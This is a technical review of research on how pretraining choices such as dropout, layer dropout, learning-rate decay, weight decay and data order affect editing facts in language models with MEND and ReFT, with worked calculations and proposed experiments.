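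The pretraining results alone justify the advice to leave dropout out of single-epoch training. They also make the editing test harder to interpret, because the models trained without dropout were already better before editing.

### The facts used in the editing test

Liu, Bauer and Manning used only BERT for the editing test. They took their facts from the ParaRel dataset. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to check whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. Each prompt is a sentence with a blank. For example, a model should complete both "Seinfeld originally aired on …" and "Seinfeld premiered on …" with NBC.

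ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a programme. Each relation has 2 to 20 patterns, with an average of 8.63. Elazar and colleagues started from existing datasets, searched Wikipedia for further wordings and added some of their own. Two more experts then checked all the patterns. In a separate check, annotators agreed with the paraphrase labels 95.5 per cent of the time.

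Liu, Bauer and Manning created edits by shuffling the objects of the facts, so *Seinfeld* might be paired with Showtime and *Homeland* with NBC. The new answers are plausible but usually false, so the model can't get a high score from what it learned in pretraining.

Guessing can still produce some correct answers. Elazar and colleagues found that always choosing a relation's most common object was right for 23 per cent of the original facts, averaged over relations. Shuffling objects within a relation doesn't change how often each one appears, so an editor that had learned only the most common new answer for each relation would still score about 23 per cent on the full dataset.

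### How the study applied MEND and ReFT

The two methods learned the facts under different conditions.

| | MEND | ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| What the edit changes | Weights | Hidden representations in layers 4, 6, 8 and 11 |
| How it learned the facts | All edits together | One concept at a time, with rank-4 interventions |
| Share of phrasings held out for testing | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Effect of pretraining without dropout | Better results after enough training | No significant difference |

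The difference for MEND was statistically significant, with p below 0.0001 over five seeds, but Liu, Bauer and Manning call the advantage slight. A small p-value doesn't imply a large effect. If they compared five runs with five others in an ordinary t-test, reaching p = 0.0001 would require the two averages to differ by about 4.5 times the standard deviation within each group. If that standard deviation were half a percentage point, a gap of 2.25 points would be enough.

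Repeating the edits with different seeds on the same two pretrained models shows whether the editing results are stable. To show that dropout caused the difference between the models, researchers need to pretrain several models with dropout and several without, since two pretraining runs can differ by chance even with identical settings.

The study's main text describes the edited model as BERT-base, but its appendix describes it as BERT-large. BERT-base has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers and about 340 million. Training on 10 billion tokens would amount to about 90 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and about 30 for the larger one. The choice of layers fits BERT-base better, because layers 4 to 11 cover most of its depth. In BERT-large, all four interventions would be in the first half of the network, leaving more layers after them that could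 alter their effect.

Each rank-4 intervention would have 6,148 parameters in BERT-base, or 24,592 for all four layers. The four-layer total in BERT-large would be 32,784. Either total is a lot of capacity for a single concept, since a rank-1 intervention in the original ReFT experiments could store up to 256 arbitrary pairs, although in a much larger model.

### What the test scores measure

The test measures how well each method generalizes a new fact from the phrasings used to teach it to other phrasings. Five per cent of ParaRel's 328 patterns is about 16, or fewer than one for every two relations, and 10 per cent is about 33. A few unusually easy or difficult patterns could therefore change the result considerably, even though each pattern applies to many facts.

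This protocol does not test MEND's main purpose, which is to make edits that its editor network has not trained on. If the held-out phrasings express facts from the editor's training, the editor can learn the new answers to those facts directly. A high score would then show that it can apply an edit from training to a new wording, but not that it can edit a fact outside its training. Testing that would require holding out whole facts.

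The study also doesn't separately report locality, or whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged, so a higher score may reflect broader changes. Suppose an edit to which TV network aired *Seinfeld* works on 90 per cent of phrasings in one model and 85 per cent in another. The first model seems easier to edit, unless the edit also changes its answer for *Friends* twice as often. The finding that models without dropout are more editable therefore applies only to success on rephrased prompts.

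### The redundancy explanation

Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact. An edit to the weights would then have to change every copy, or the old answer may survive. They suggest that ReFT avoids this problem because it works in orthogonal subspaces, where distances between representations matter less.

The first part of this explanation fits the purpose of dropout and the small calculation above, in which spreading an answer over two neurons worked better. But the study did not measure how the models stored facts. It inferred redundancy from the editing results, so those results aren't independent evidence for it.

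Copies don't necessarily make an edit harder, either, because the model adds up the contributions from all its layers. Suppose the old answer's score is 4 higher than the new answer's. Whether one layer supplies this whole lead or two layers supply 2 each, an edit that adds 5 to the new answer's score puts it ahead without erasing the old copies.

Copies of a fact would be a problem for editing if different wordings used different copies. Suppose "originally aired on" gives a weight matrix the input (1, 0) and "premiered on" gives it (0, 1), each with its own copy of the fact. Their dot product is 0, so a raw gradient step on the first wording has no effect on the second. If both wordings gave (1, 0), the whole edit would carry over. If this version of the explanation is right, researchers should find that models trained with dropout use more separate components for different wordings of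 the same fact than models trained without it.

However, training on most of the phrasings should reduce the problem, because the editor can learn to change several copies at once. The problem would do the most harm after an edit based on one wording, which the study did not test.

Copies would also be a problem if one part of the network compensated when an edit changed another part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset. In their examples, when they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer. Layer 20, for example, partly made up for the loss of layer 18's original output.

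This model was trained without dropout of any kind, so compensation can arise without it. McGrath and colleagues had no matching model trained with dropout, so dropout might still increase the effect. Their experiment also removed the output of attention layers, whereas MEND usually makes small changes to MLP weights, so a network that compensates for a missing layer won't necessarily resist an edit.

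A model can recover an answer after damage even if it has stored the fact only once. In the same model, some late MLP layers lowered the score of the leading answer. When the researchers removed an attention layer that supported this answer, these MLP layers lowered it less, which restored part of the score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several model families and sizes after removing single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden representation. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

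BERT may also never have learned many of the facts, and a model can't have redundant copies of a fact it never learned. Elazar and colleagues tested the original BERT-base on ParaRel, letting it choose only among the possible objects for each relation. It answered 45.8 per cent of the standard prompts correctly, and for 37 per cent of the facts it failed with every phrasing. The models in the dropout study were trained on different data, so their figures will differ. If MEND also works better without dropout on facts the model doesn't know, redundancy can't explain that part of the advantage.

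### Better models may be easier to edit

The models without dropout were better at language modelling and at all the other tests, which could explain the MEND result even if the models did not differ in redundancy. A better model may have more similar hidden representations for two sentences with the same meaning, so an edit to one would carry over more fully to the other. If two wordings give input vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.7, a raw gradient step on the first shifts the output for the second by 70 per cent as much as for the first. If the similarity is 0.9, the output for the second shifts by 90 per cent as much.

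ParaRel is well suited to testing this because it was built to measure whether a model answers consistently when the same fact is phrased differently. For each fact, Elazar and colleagues compared the model's answers to every pair of phrasings and counted how often they matched, whether or not they were correct. A relation with 8 phrasings has 28 pairs per fact. More accurate models were generally more consistent.

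| Model | Correct answers, % | Same answer to both phrasings, % |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 |

BERT-base was also more consistent on facts that it could retrieve with at least one phrasing, giving the same answer to 63.8 per cent of pairs of phrasings, compared with 46.5 per cent for other facts. These comparisons show that some models answer rephrased prompts more consistently than others before any edit, but they don't show that knowledge causes consistency, since the models also differ in training and design. If Liu, Bauer and Manning's models without dropout had higher ParaRel consistency before editing, that might be enough to explain MEND's slight advantage.

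Dropout may also change the weights in ways unrelated to copies of facts. In the image experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, the model trained with dropout had smaller gradients but ended up further from its starting weights than the model trained without it. The same weight change could therefore have different effects in the two models. MEND can adapt to some of this, because it learns its own step sizes and normalises the gradients for each model, but nobody has tested whether it adapts fully.

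### Why ReFT may have shown no difference

The study found no significant difference between the two kinds of model under ReFT, which is not enough to support its abstract's description of them as equivalent. Dropout may have no effect on ReFT, or its effect may be too small for the experiment to detect. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then show that the true difference is very likely smaller.

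The claim that dropout affects MEND but not ReFT needs a further test, which compares the two effects directly:

(MEND without dropout − MEND with dropout) − (ReFT without dropout − ReFT with dropout)

Suppose the gain from removing dropout is 2 points for MEND, with a standard error of 0.4, and 1 point for ReFT, with a standard error of 1. Only the MEND gain is significant. But if the two estimates are independent, the difference between the gains is 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.1, so these results would not show that dropout affects the methods differently.

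ReFT may also have had little room to improve, because its task was easy. It had a separate set of interventions for each concept and several phrasings to learn from. If removing dropout halves the number of errors, a success rate of 80 per cent rises to 90, but a success rate of 98 per cent rises only to 99, which is much harder to detect. MEND had a harder task, since one editor network had to handle all the edits. A fair comparison would make the two tasks equally difficult, for example by training one ReFT intervention on all the facts or giving it fewer phrasings.

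The argument from orthogonal subspaces is the weakest part of the explanation. LoReFT's orthonormal rows confine the edit to a few directions, but the new values, Wh + b, can depend on every entry of h, so the edit can still move the representations of two phrasings further apart. For example, if R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.5) and b = 2, and two phrasings have the representations (0.5, 1) and (0.9, 3), the edit changes these to (2.5, 1) and (3.5, 3). The first entries were 0.4 apart before the edit and are 1 apart after it, because each new first entry includes half of the second entry, and the second entries are 2 apart.

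Distance also matters for locality. The theorem by Liu, Li and colleagues shows that a ReFT edit that generalises well can disturb an unrelated fact close to the edited one, even though the rows of R are orthonormal. Editing an orthogonal subspace therefore doesn't make distance irrelevant in general. This is consistent with the finding that ReFT worked equally well on new phrasings, because the theorem concerns the edit's effect on other facts.

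Orthogonal directions can't explain the result here by keeping edits from interfering with one another, because each concept had its own intervention and no other edits were present. They could in principle prevent interference among several edits if each edit used its own direction.

There is a simpler reason why ReFT might depend less on how a model stores facts. Its training adjusts the interventions directly until the model gives the new answer. In BERT-base, the last intervention acts close to the output, so it can override what the earlier layers computed, whether the old answer came from one place or several. However, MEND also edited late layers in the original BERT experiments, so a late position alone doesn't explain why the two methods gave different results.

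### Dropping whole layers

*Don't Drop Dropout*, published by Elhoushi and colleagues in September 2026, studies layer dropout, also called stochastic depth, which skips whole transformer blocks at random during training. This is a different technique from the one in the 2025 study, which the paper's title seems to contradict. Elhoushi and colleagues did not test ordinary dropout, which drops single activations, and they cite the finding by Liu, Bauer and Manning that it harms single-epoch training.

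Layer dropout skips blocks at random during training, choosing separately for each sequence. A skipped block adds nothing to the residual stream, so the hidden representation passes to the next block unchanged. Skipping a block saves nearly all its computation, whereas setting scattered activations to zero usually saves no time on real hardware.

The best results came from skipping later layers more often and reducing all the rates to zero over the course of training. For layer l of L and training step t of T, both counted from zero, the rate is

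p(l, t) = p_max × l/(L − 1) × (1 − t/(T − 1))

The average skip rate over all layers and steps is p_max/4, so a maximum rate of 0.8 reduces training computation by 20 per cent, excluding the embeddings. The program skips the last layer 80 per cent of the time at the first step, and by the end it skips no layers.

In models with 271 to 906 million parameters, skipping every layer at a constant rate of 10 per cent raised the validation loss by 1.3 to 1.6 per cent, while the recommended schedule raised it by only 0.1 to 0.8 per cent for the same saving in computation. Elhoushi and colleagues ran more than 2,400 training experiments, and the table shows their largest models.

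| Parameters | Maximum rate | Training computation saved | Validation loss | Loss with alternate layers skipped | Loss after three quarters of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 0% | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 15% | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 0% | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 20% | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 25% | 1.663 | 1.991 | 1.777 |

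Layer dropout slightly improved the 1.8-billion-parameter model and slightly worsened the 3.9-billion-parameter one. The largest saving, 25 per cent, came at 8.2 billion parameters, but the comparison includes no model of that size without dropout, so it doesn't directly show how dropout affected the loss there.

The larger benefit came after training, when models trained with layer dropout could still work after the researchers removed some of their layers. This also allowed faster text generation through self-speculative decoding, in which a subset of the model's layers drafts several tokens and the full model checks them. With this method, the 3.9-billion-parameter model trained with layer dropout generated text 1.54 times as fast as in normal use, compared with 1.02 times for the model trained without it.

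These results support one part of the redundancy explanation, that a network can learn to depend less on any one of its parts if training randomly removes them. The effect lasted after the dropout rate had fallen to zero. But tolerating missing layers doesn't show that a network stores several copies of each fact, since the remaining layers may just process the altered representations better. Ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1 also disturbs a network much less than removing a whole block. The main experiments don't include an editing test, so they don't show whether layer dropout makes a model harder to edit.

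### An experiment to separate redundancy from quality

The two 1.8-billion-parameter models in the table would make a good first test. Their validation losses differ by less than 1 per cent, but the one trained with layer dropout tolerates missing layers far better. If redundancy hinders MEND, that model should be harder to edit, even though its loss is slightly lower. If MEND's success depends mainly on the model's general quality, the two should be about equally easy to edit. This comparison wasn't possible in the 2025 study, because the models trained without dropout were also the better ones.

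A test of ordinary dropout would need new pretraining runs and a direct measure of redundancy.

1. Pretrain at least five BERT models with dropout and five without, changing the random seed for pretraining each time, and save copies of the models throughout.
2. Pair the saved models so that each pair has the same validation loss. One set of pairs can use models without dropout from earlier in training. Another can give the models with dropout extra training. Using both sets helps to separate the effect of dropout from that of training length.
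3. Record each model's original answer to every ParaRel prompt, its confidence in that answer and its consistency across phrasings. Compare edits only between facts for which these values are similar.
4. Measure redundancy before editing by replacing the outputs of parts of the network, alone and in pairs, with their outputs for other prompts, as McGrath and colleagues did for single layers.
5. Apply MEND and ReFT to the same edits, with the same phrasings for training and testing. Hold out whole facts from MEND's editor training, and adjust the difficulty so that neither method is close to 0 or 100 per cent.
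6. Score new phrasings and locality separately, including prompts about other subjects in the same relation.

For step 4, let D(A) be the fall in the original answer's score after replacing the output of part A, and let D(A, B) be the fall after replacing the outputs of both A and B. A simple measure of redundancy is

D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose replacing the outputs of both A and B lowers the score by 4. If either part can supply the whole answer alone, D(A) and D(B) are both 0, and the measure is 4. If A and B instead contribute 3 and 1 independently, the measure is 0. Keeping the final normalisation factor fixed would stop researchers from mistaking the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found for a second copy. Some compensation could still have other causes, so researchers should also check whether different phrasings depend on different parts.

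| Comparison | If redundancy hinders MEND | If general quality explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| Models matched for quality | MEND still works better without dropout | The difference disappears |
| Facts the models didn't know before editing | Little or no difference | MEND still works better on the better model |
| Facts within one model, matched for confidence and consistency | More redundant facts are harder to edit | Redundancy makes no difference |
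| The two 1.8-billion-parameter models | The one trained with layer dropout is harder to edit | Both are about equally easy to edit |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case matching the models would reduce the difference without removing it. The last comparison would be the easiest place to start, because Elhoushi and colleagues have already trained both models.

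## How training length and weight decay change the effect of weight updates

In the dropout study, MEND worked better without dropout only after enough training, so training length may affect how a model responds to edits. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a weight change of a given size does more harm the longer the model has trained, which they call progressive sensitivity. They tested random noise and fine-tuning, but mention model editing only as another setting where the effect might appear.

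### Adding noise to the weights

The simplest test adds random noise to every weight:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

θ is the pretrained weights, γ sets the strength of the noise, and Σ holds the variances of the weights at random initialisation. If a layer's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, then γ = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, however long the model has trained.

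Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They used a separate run for each token budget and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to zero by the end of each run. All the models used dropout at a rate of 0.1, so dropout does not prevent the effect, although it may change its size.

They measured perplexity on held-out web text before and after adding the noise. For any fixed noise level, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. At first the noisy models still improved with more pretraining, because the gains from training were larger than the added damage. Later the damage grew faster than the gains, so the noisy models' perplexity followed a U-shaped curve. With invented numbers, if training lowers perplexity from 40 to 36 and then 34, while the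 damage from noise grows from 2 to 4 and then 8, the noisy models have perplexities of 42, 40 and 42.

On the right-hand side of this curve, further pretraining makes the model worse after a later modification, which Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. With stronger noise, the turning point came after fewer pretraining tokens.

### Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate

Fine-tuning moves weights in a particular direction, and the distance it moves them is harder to control. Springer and colleagues kept this distance roughly constant by fixing the learning rate. In the 30-million-parameter model, the distance was approximately proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pretraining.

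As with noise, fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At high learning rates, the fine-tuned models sometimes also got worse at the new task.

A longer-trained model can avoid this damage if a smaller learning rate is enough to learn the new task, but this worked for only some of the tasks that Springer and colleagues tested. They chose the best learning rate for each task separately at each token budget. Perplexity on web text still eventually rose with longer pretraining for four of the six tasks shown in the paper, including mathematics and Python code. On two tasks, performance on the task itself also declined.

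### Results for larger models

For larger models, Springer and colleagues used public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints to follow instructions on the Anthropic-HH dataset, choosing the best learning rate for each. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, the longer-trained version performed about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, even though it was the better model before fine-tuning.

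When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept rising with longer pretraining. Its accuracy on some text benchmarks fell, and on PIQA the fall outweighed the gains from pretraining.

OLMo-2-7B showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. That is roughly 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B at the same token count, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough. If the turning point depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it only after well over 10 trillion tokens. Some models used in editing studies are in that range, such as Llama-3-8B, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter.

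The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as training length. The small models were meant to avoid this weakness.

### Why a better network can be more fragile

Springer and colleagues also studied a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It multiplies its input by two d × d matrices, W₁W₂, and learns to match a fixed target matrix. A matrix can be split into independent components, each with a strength σ called a singular value. When the weights start very small, the network learns the target's components in order, from strongest to weakest.

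Suppose noise with variance γ² is added to every entry of both matrices. When the network learns component n, its expected loss with noise changes by

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

Learning the component removes σₙ² from the loss. It also makes the weights larger, and because the weights of each matrix multiply the noise in the other, this adds 2dγ²σₙ to the loss. Learning a component therefore makes the noisy network worse whenever σₙ is less than 2dγ². For example, let d = 3 and γ² = 1/6, so that 2dγ² = 1, and let the target have components of strength 4, 2 and 0.5.

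| Components learned | Loss without noise | Loss with noise | Damage from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.25 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 9 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 7 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The third component makes the undisturbed network perfect but the noisy network slightly worse.

For fine-tuning, the theory assumes that the new task has the same components with different strengths, σ′. Fine-tuning moves each learned component from σₙ to σ′ₙ, which adds (σ′ₙ − σₙ)² to the loss on the original task. Components that the network has not yet learned stay at zero, so fine-tuning cannot damage them. Longer pretraining therefore increases the number of components that fine-tuning can damage. If σ′ₙ is more than twice σₙ, the added loss exceeds the σₙ² reduction that came from learning the component. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the turning point, but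 the network then learns the new task less well.

This shows how progressive sensitivity can arise without any fault in pretraining. It is less informative about single edits, because fine-tuning in this theory changes every component the network has learned, whereas MEND changes the weights in only a few directions.

### Token count or a falling learning rate

Later studies reproduced the growing sensitivity but disagree about its cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute it mainly to the falling learning rate during pretraining. Their argument is based on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. In a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature H, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηH, so the distance shrinks only if H is less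 than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, training can't settle where the curvature is above 200, but with 0.001 the limit rises to 2,000. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets the model move into sharper regions, where a given weight change raises the loss more. Large language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so the limit applies to them only loosely.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in five families of pretrained models by adding noise to the weights and measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without it. Sharpness rose over pretraining in all five. The most informative cases were SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant until near the end of training and then lowered it. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. In SmolLM3, the amount of general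 ability lost in fine-tuning changed little over billions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

The small-model experiment by Springer and colleagues can't separate this explanation from the effect of training on more tokens. All the models ended with a learning rate of zero, and they still became more sensitive with more tokens. But each run stretched the same schedule over its whole length, so a run with 32 times as many tokens also spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates.

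Other results also point to the learning rate:

- Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters at a constant learning rate after the initial warm-up. These models did better after fine-tuning than models trained with a falling rate, even when the latter were better before it.
- *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that higher learning rates reduced the error from quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory. But differences between schedules showed that the learning rate at any one moment could not explain the whole effect.

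Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that this sensitivity can be reduced. They trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low after a small disturbance. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with the usual optimiser, when both models reached the same loss on the code. SAM still helped when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so the benefit did not come simply from slower training.

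They then used SAM for only the last 50 billion tokens of training OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. This reduced the loss of general ability by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset and by 35 per cent after instruction tuning, but did not help after fine-tuning on music data.

The harm from overtraining also depends on how the model is fine-tuned, not just on the checkpoint. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) retested OLMo-1B checkpoints and reduced the harm by changing gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss instead of switching abruptly.

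*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also provides some evidence from BERT, the model in the dropout study. Its fine-tuning experiments started from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. Longer pretraining could make the results of fine-tuning less stable under small disturbances. In small image models, longer pretraining made them more stable.

### Weight decay and plasticity

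Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, the optimiser most often used for language models, it follows the ordinary gradient update:

θₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − ηλθₜ

θₜ is the weight before the step, θ′ₜ is its value after the gradient update, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.0004 and the common default λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient loses about 4 per cent of its size over 1,000 steps. With λ = 1.0 it loses about 33 per cent.

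Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested how weight decay affects later fine-tuning. They define plasticity as how well a pretrained model performs on a new task after being fine-tuned on it. This differs from sensitivity, which concerns damage to the model's existing abilities.

As their main check on other settings, they pretrained nine OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters, one for each combination of three weight decays (0.1, 0.6 and 1.0) and three learning rates (0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0008). They fine-tuned each model separately on six reasoning datasets, covering mathematics, medicine, biomedical research, reading comprehension and mixed subjects, which gave 54 fine-tuned models. At each learning rate, higher weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning. The pattern also held across 216 further runs with varied fine-tuning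 settings.

The best model before fine-tuning was not always the best one afterwards. For each group of models, the table gives the best weight decay among the values tried.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
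| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did better after fine-tuning. Even the model with a decay of 1.0 and a loss of 2.706 did better than the default after fine-tuning. But a decay of 10 badly damaged pretraining. The best weight decay also fell with longer training. And 140 tokens per parameter is still far below the ratios at which OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune.

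Han and colleagues' experiments show that weight decay improved fine-tuning, and they propose three mechanisms to explain why. Higher decay made it easier for a simple linear classifier to separate hidden representations by sentiment in film reviews and by topic in news articles. It lowered the effective rank of the attention matrices, and a decay of 1.0 roughly halved it for the matrices that determine which tokens attend to each other. It also narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on new text, a sign that the model had memorised less. Han and colleagues say that the links between these mechanisms and the improvement are only correlational.

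### What this predicts for weight edits

If a MEND edit behaves like the other weight changes, an edit of equal size should change a longer-trained model's outputs on unrelated inputs more. The noise test by Rofin and colleagues comes close to measuring this. It uses the same divergence that MEND's training uses to penalise such changes, except that the two outputs are in the opposite order. Watts and colleagues use random noise to stand in for weight changes that include fact updating, for which they cite De Cao and colleagues. However, neither the Rofin study nor the Watts study edited a fact.

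The prediction depends heavily on the words "of equal size". For a small weight change Δ, Watts and colleagues approximate the rise in pretraining loss as

½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the change. Suppose longer training makes every output twice as sensitive to the weights, which raises the curvature about fourfold. An edit of the same size then does four times the damage. But the edited answer has become more sensitive too, so an edit half as large is enough, and it does ½² × 4 = 1 times the original damage. Locality at a given level of edit success gets worse only if unrelated answers become sensitive faster than the edited one.

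MEND can make this kind of adjustment because its editor trains on the particular model it will edit. It may also find low-curvature directions, whereas random noise tests the average direction. The fine-tuning results suggest that adjustment has limits, because choosing the best learning rate did not always prevent the damage. Long sequences of edits might cause more damage, since they move the weights much further than a single edit.

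Researchers could test this directly on the public OLMo checkpoints. They could train a MEND editor for each checkpoint, make the same edits, and compare locality twice, once at equal update size and once at equal edit success.

The effect of weight decay is harder to predict. Han and colleagues fine-tuned on about 54,000 to 395,000 examples per reasoning dataset, so their better results don't show that a model will learn a single corrected fact more easily. The models that learned new tasks best sometimes lost more of their earlier ability, which would reduce locality in editing. Higher decay also made the weights smaller, so an update of fixed size changes them proportionally more.

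### Sensitivity to changed hidden representations

ReFT doesn't change the weights, so we can't predict how it will behave from progressive sensitivity to weight changes. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning rotated hidden representations further in checkpoints taken after the learning rate had fallen, but those rotations resulted from changing the weights. A test for ReFT would change the representations directly, by the same amount in each checkpoint, and measure how the output changes.

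Sensitivity could grow here too, judging by the two-matrix network. Adding noise with variance γ² to that network's hidden vector raises its expected squared error by γ² times the sum of the learned strengths. In the example above, that sum is 0.67 after the network has learned one component, 1 after two and 1.08 after three.

Real transformers seem to behave less simply. Janiak and colleagues found that the jumps in output between stable regions became sharper with more training. A small ReFT edit might therefore change a longer-trained model's output less, while a larger edit might change it more abruptly. Their experiment did not test facts, so it doesn't show how training length affects factual edits.

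Weight decay could affect ReFT through a different mechanism, because LoReFT and BaFT both rely on linear functions of the hidden representation. They might work better if higher decay makes facts easier to separate linearly, as it did for sentiment and topic, but Han and colleagues did not test representations of individual facts.

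## How data order, fact frequency and architecture change what can be edited

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) found that the order in which small transformers learn two tasks can determine whether a later change to one also affects the other. It also directly measured how much the two tasks relied on the same components inside the networks, whereas the dropout study inferred redundancy from its editing results.

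### Two copying tasks

Both tasks use strings of five symbols. The answer is the first symbol in the copy-first task and the last symbol in the copy-last task. Each prompt contains four strings with their answers, then a fifth without one, and the network must infer the rule from the examples. If the examples follow the pattern "kqzbn:k", the answer for "jaegm" is "j".

Bruijns and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 20,000 of these sequences. One group was trained on an even mixture of the two tasks throughout. The other started with 90 per cent copy-last sequences and 10 per cent copy-first, then moved gradually to an even mixture. All 100 networks with the uneven start reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on new sequences in both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 evenly trained networks did.

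Most of the other evenly trained networks seem to have memorised the training sequences. On new sequences they scored about 50 per cent, as they would by choosing at random whether to copy the first or last symbol. But memorisation can't be the only obstacle, because when every pass used fresh sequences, none of 20 evenly trained networks learned both tasks, compared with 19 of 20 that had the uneven start.

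The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks by answering with a special symbol. A tenth of the fine-tuning sequences came from the other task and kept their normal answers. The evenly trained networks began to refuse that other task too, especially early in fine-tuning, and their accuracy on it dropped before recovering. The networks with the uneven start rarely refused it.

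Starting with mostly copy-first sequences worked just as well. A constant 85:15 mixture also reduced the spillover, so the gradual shift in proportions is probably not necessary. In all the successful schedules, the network learns one task before the other.

### Evidence from inside the networks

To find out which components each task needed, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average over many inputs. They also ran a network on a sequence whose examples followed the wrong rule and replaced one component's values with those from a run with the right rule. The table gives averages in per cent.

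| Test | Even mixture: copy-first | Even mixture: copy-last | Uneven start: copy-first | Uneven start: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left without second-layer attention | 51.9 | 42.9 | 2.06 | 99.1 |
| Lost accuracy recovered by restoring the attention keys | 99.8 | 99.3 | 81.2 | 39.0 |
| Lost accuracy recovered by restoring the MLP layer's input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 54.9 | 89.3 |

Removing second-layer attention damaged performance on both tasks in the evenly trained networks. In the networks with an uneven start, it destroyed performance on copy-first but left copy-last almost intact.

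The first row could also arise if the networks with the uneven start had only a default rule and a component that overrides it, because a network that always copied the last symbol would score about 0 and 100. The other two rows make this less likely. Restoring the MLP layer's input recovered most of the copy-last accuracy, so that input must carry information about which rule applies. The separation is only partial, because each component could recover some accuracy on both tasks, and individual networks varied widely.

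These measurements are stronger evidence than edit success alone because the researchers made them before fine-tuning, using methods that don't depend on its outcome. After fine-tuning, refusal also relied on the components that had been most important for the original tasks. If the study had measured only refusals, many other causes could have explained the spillover.

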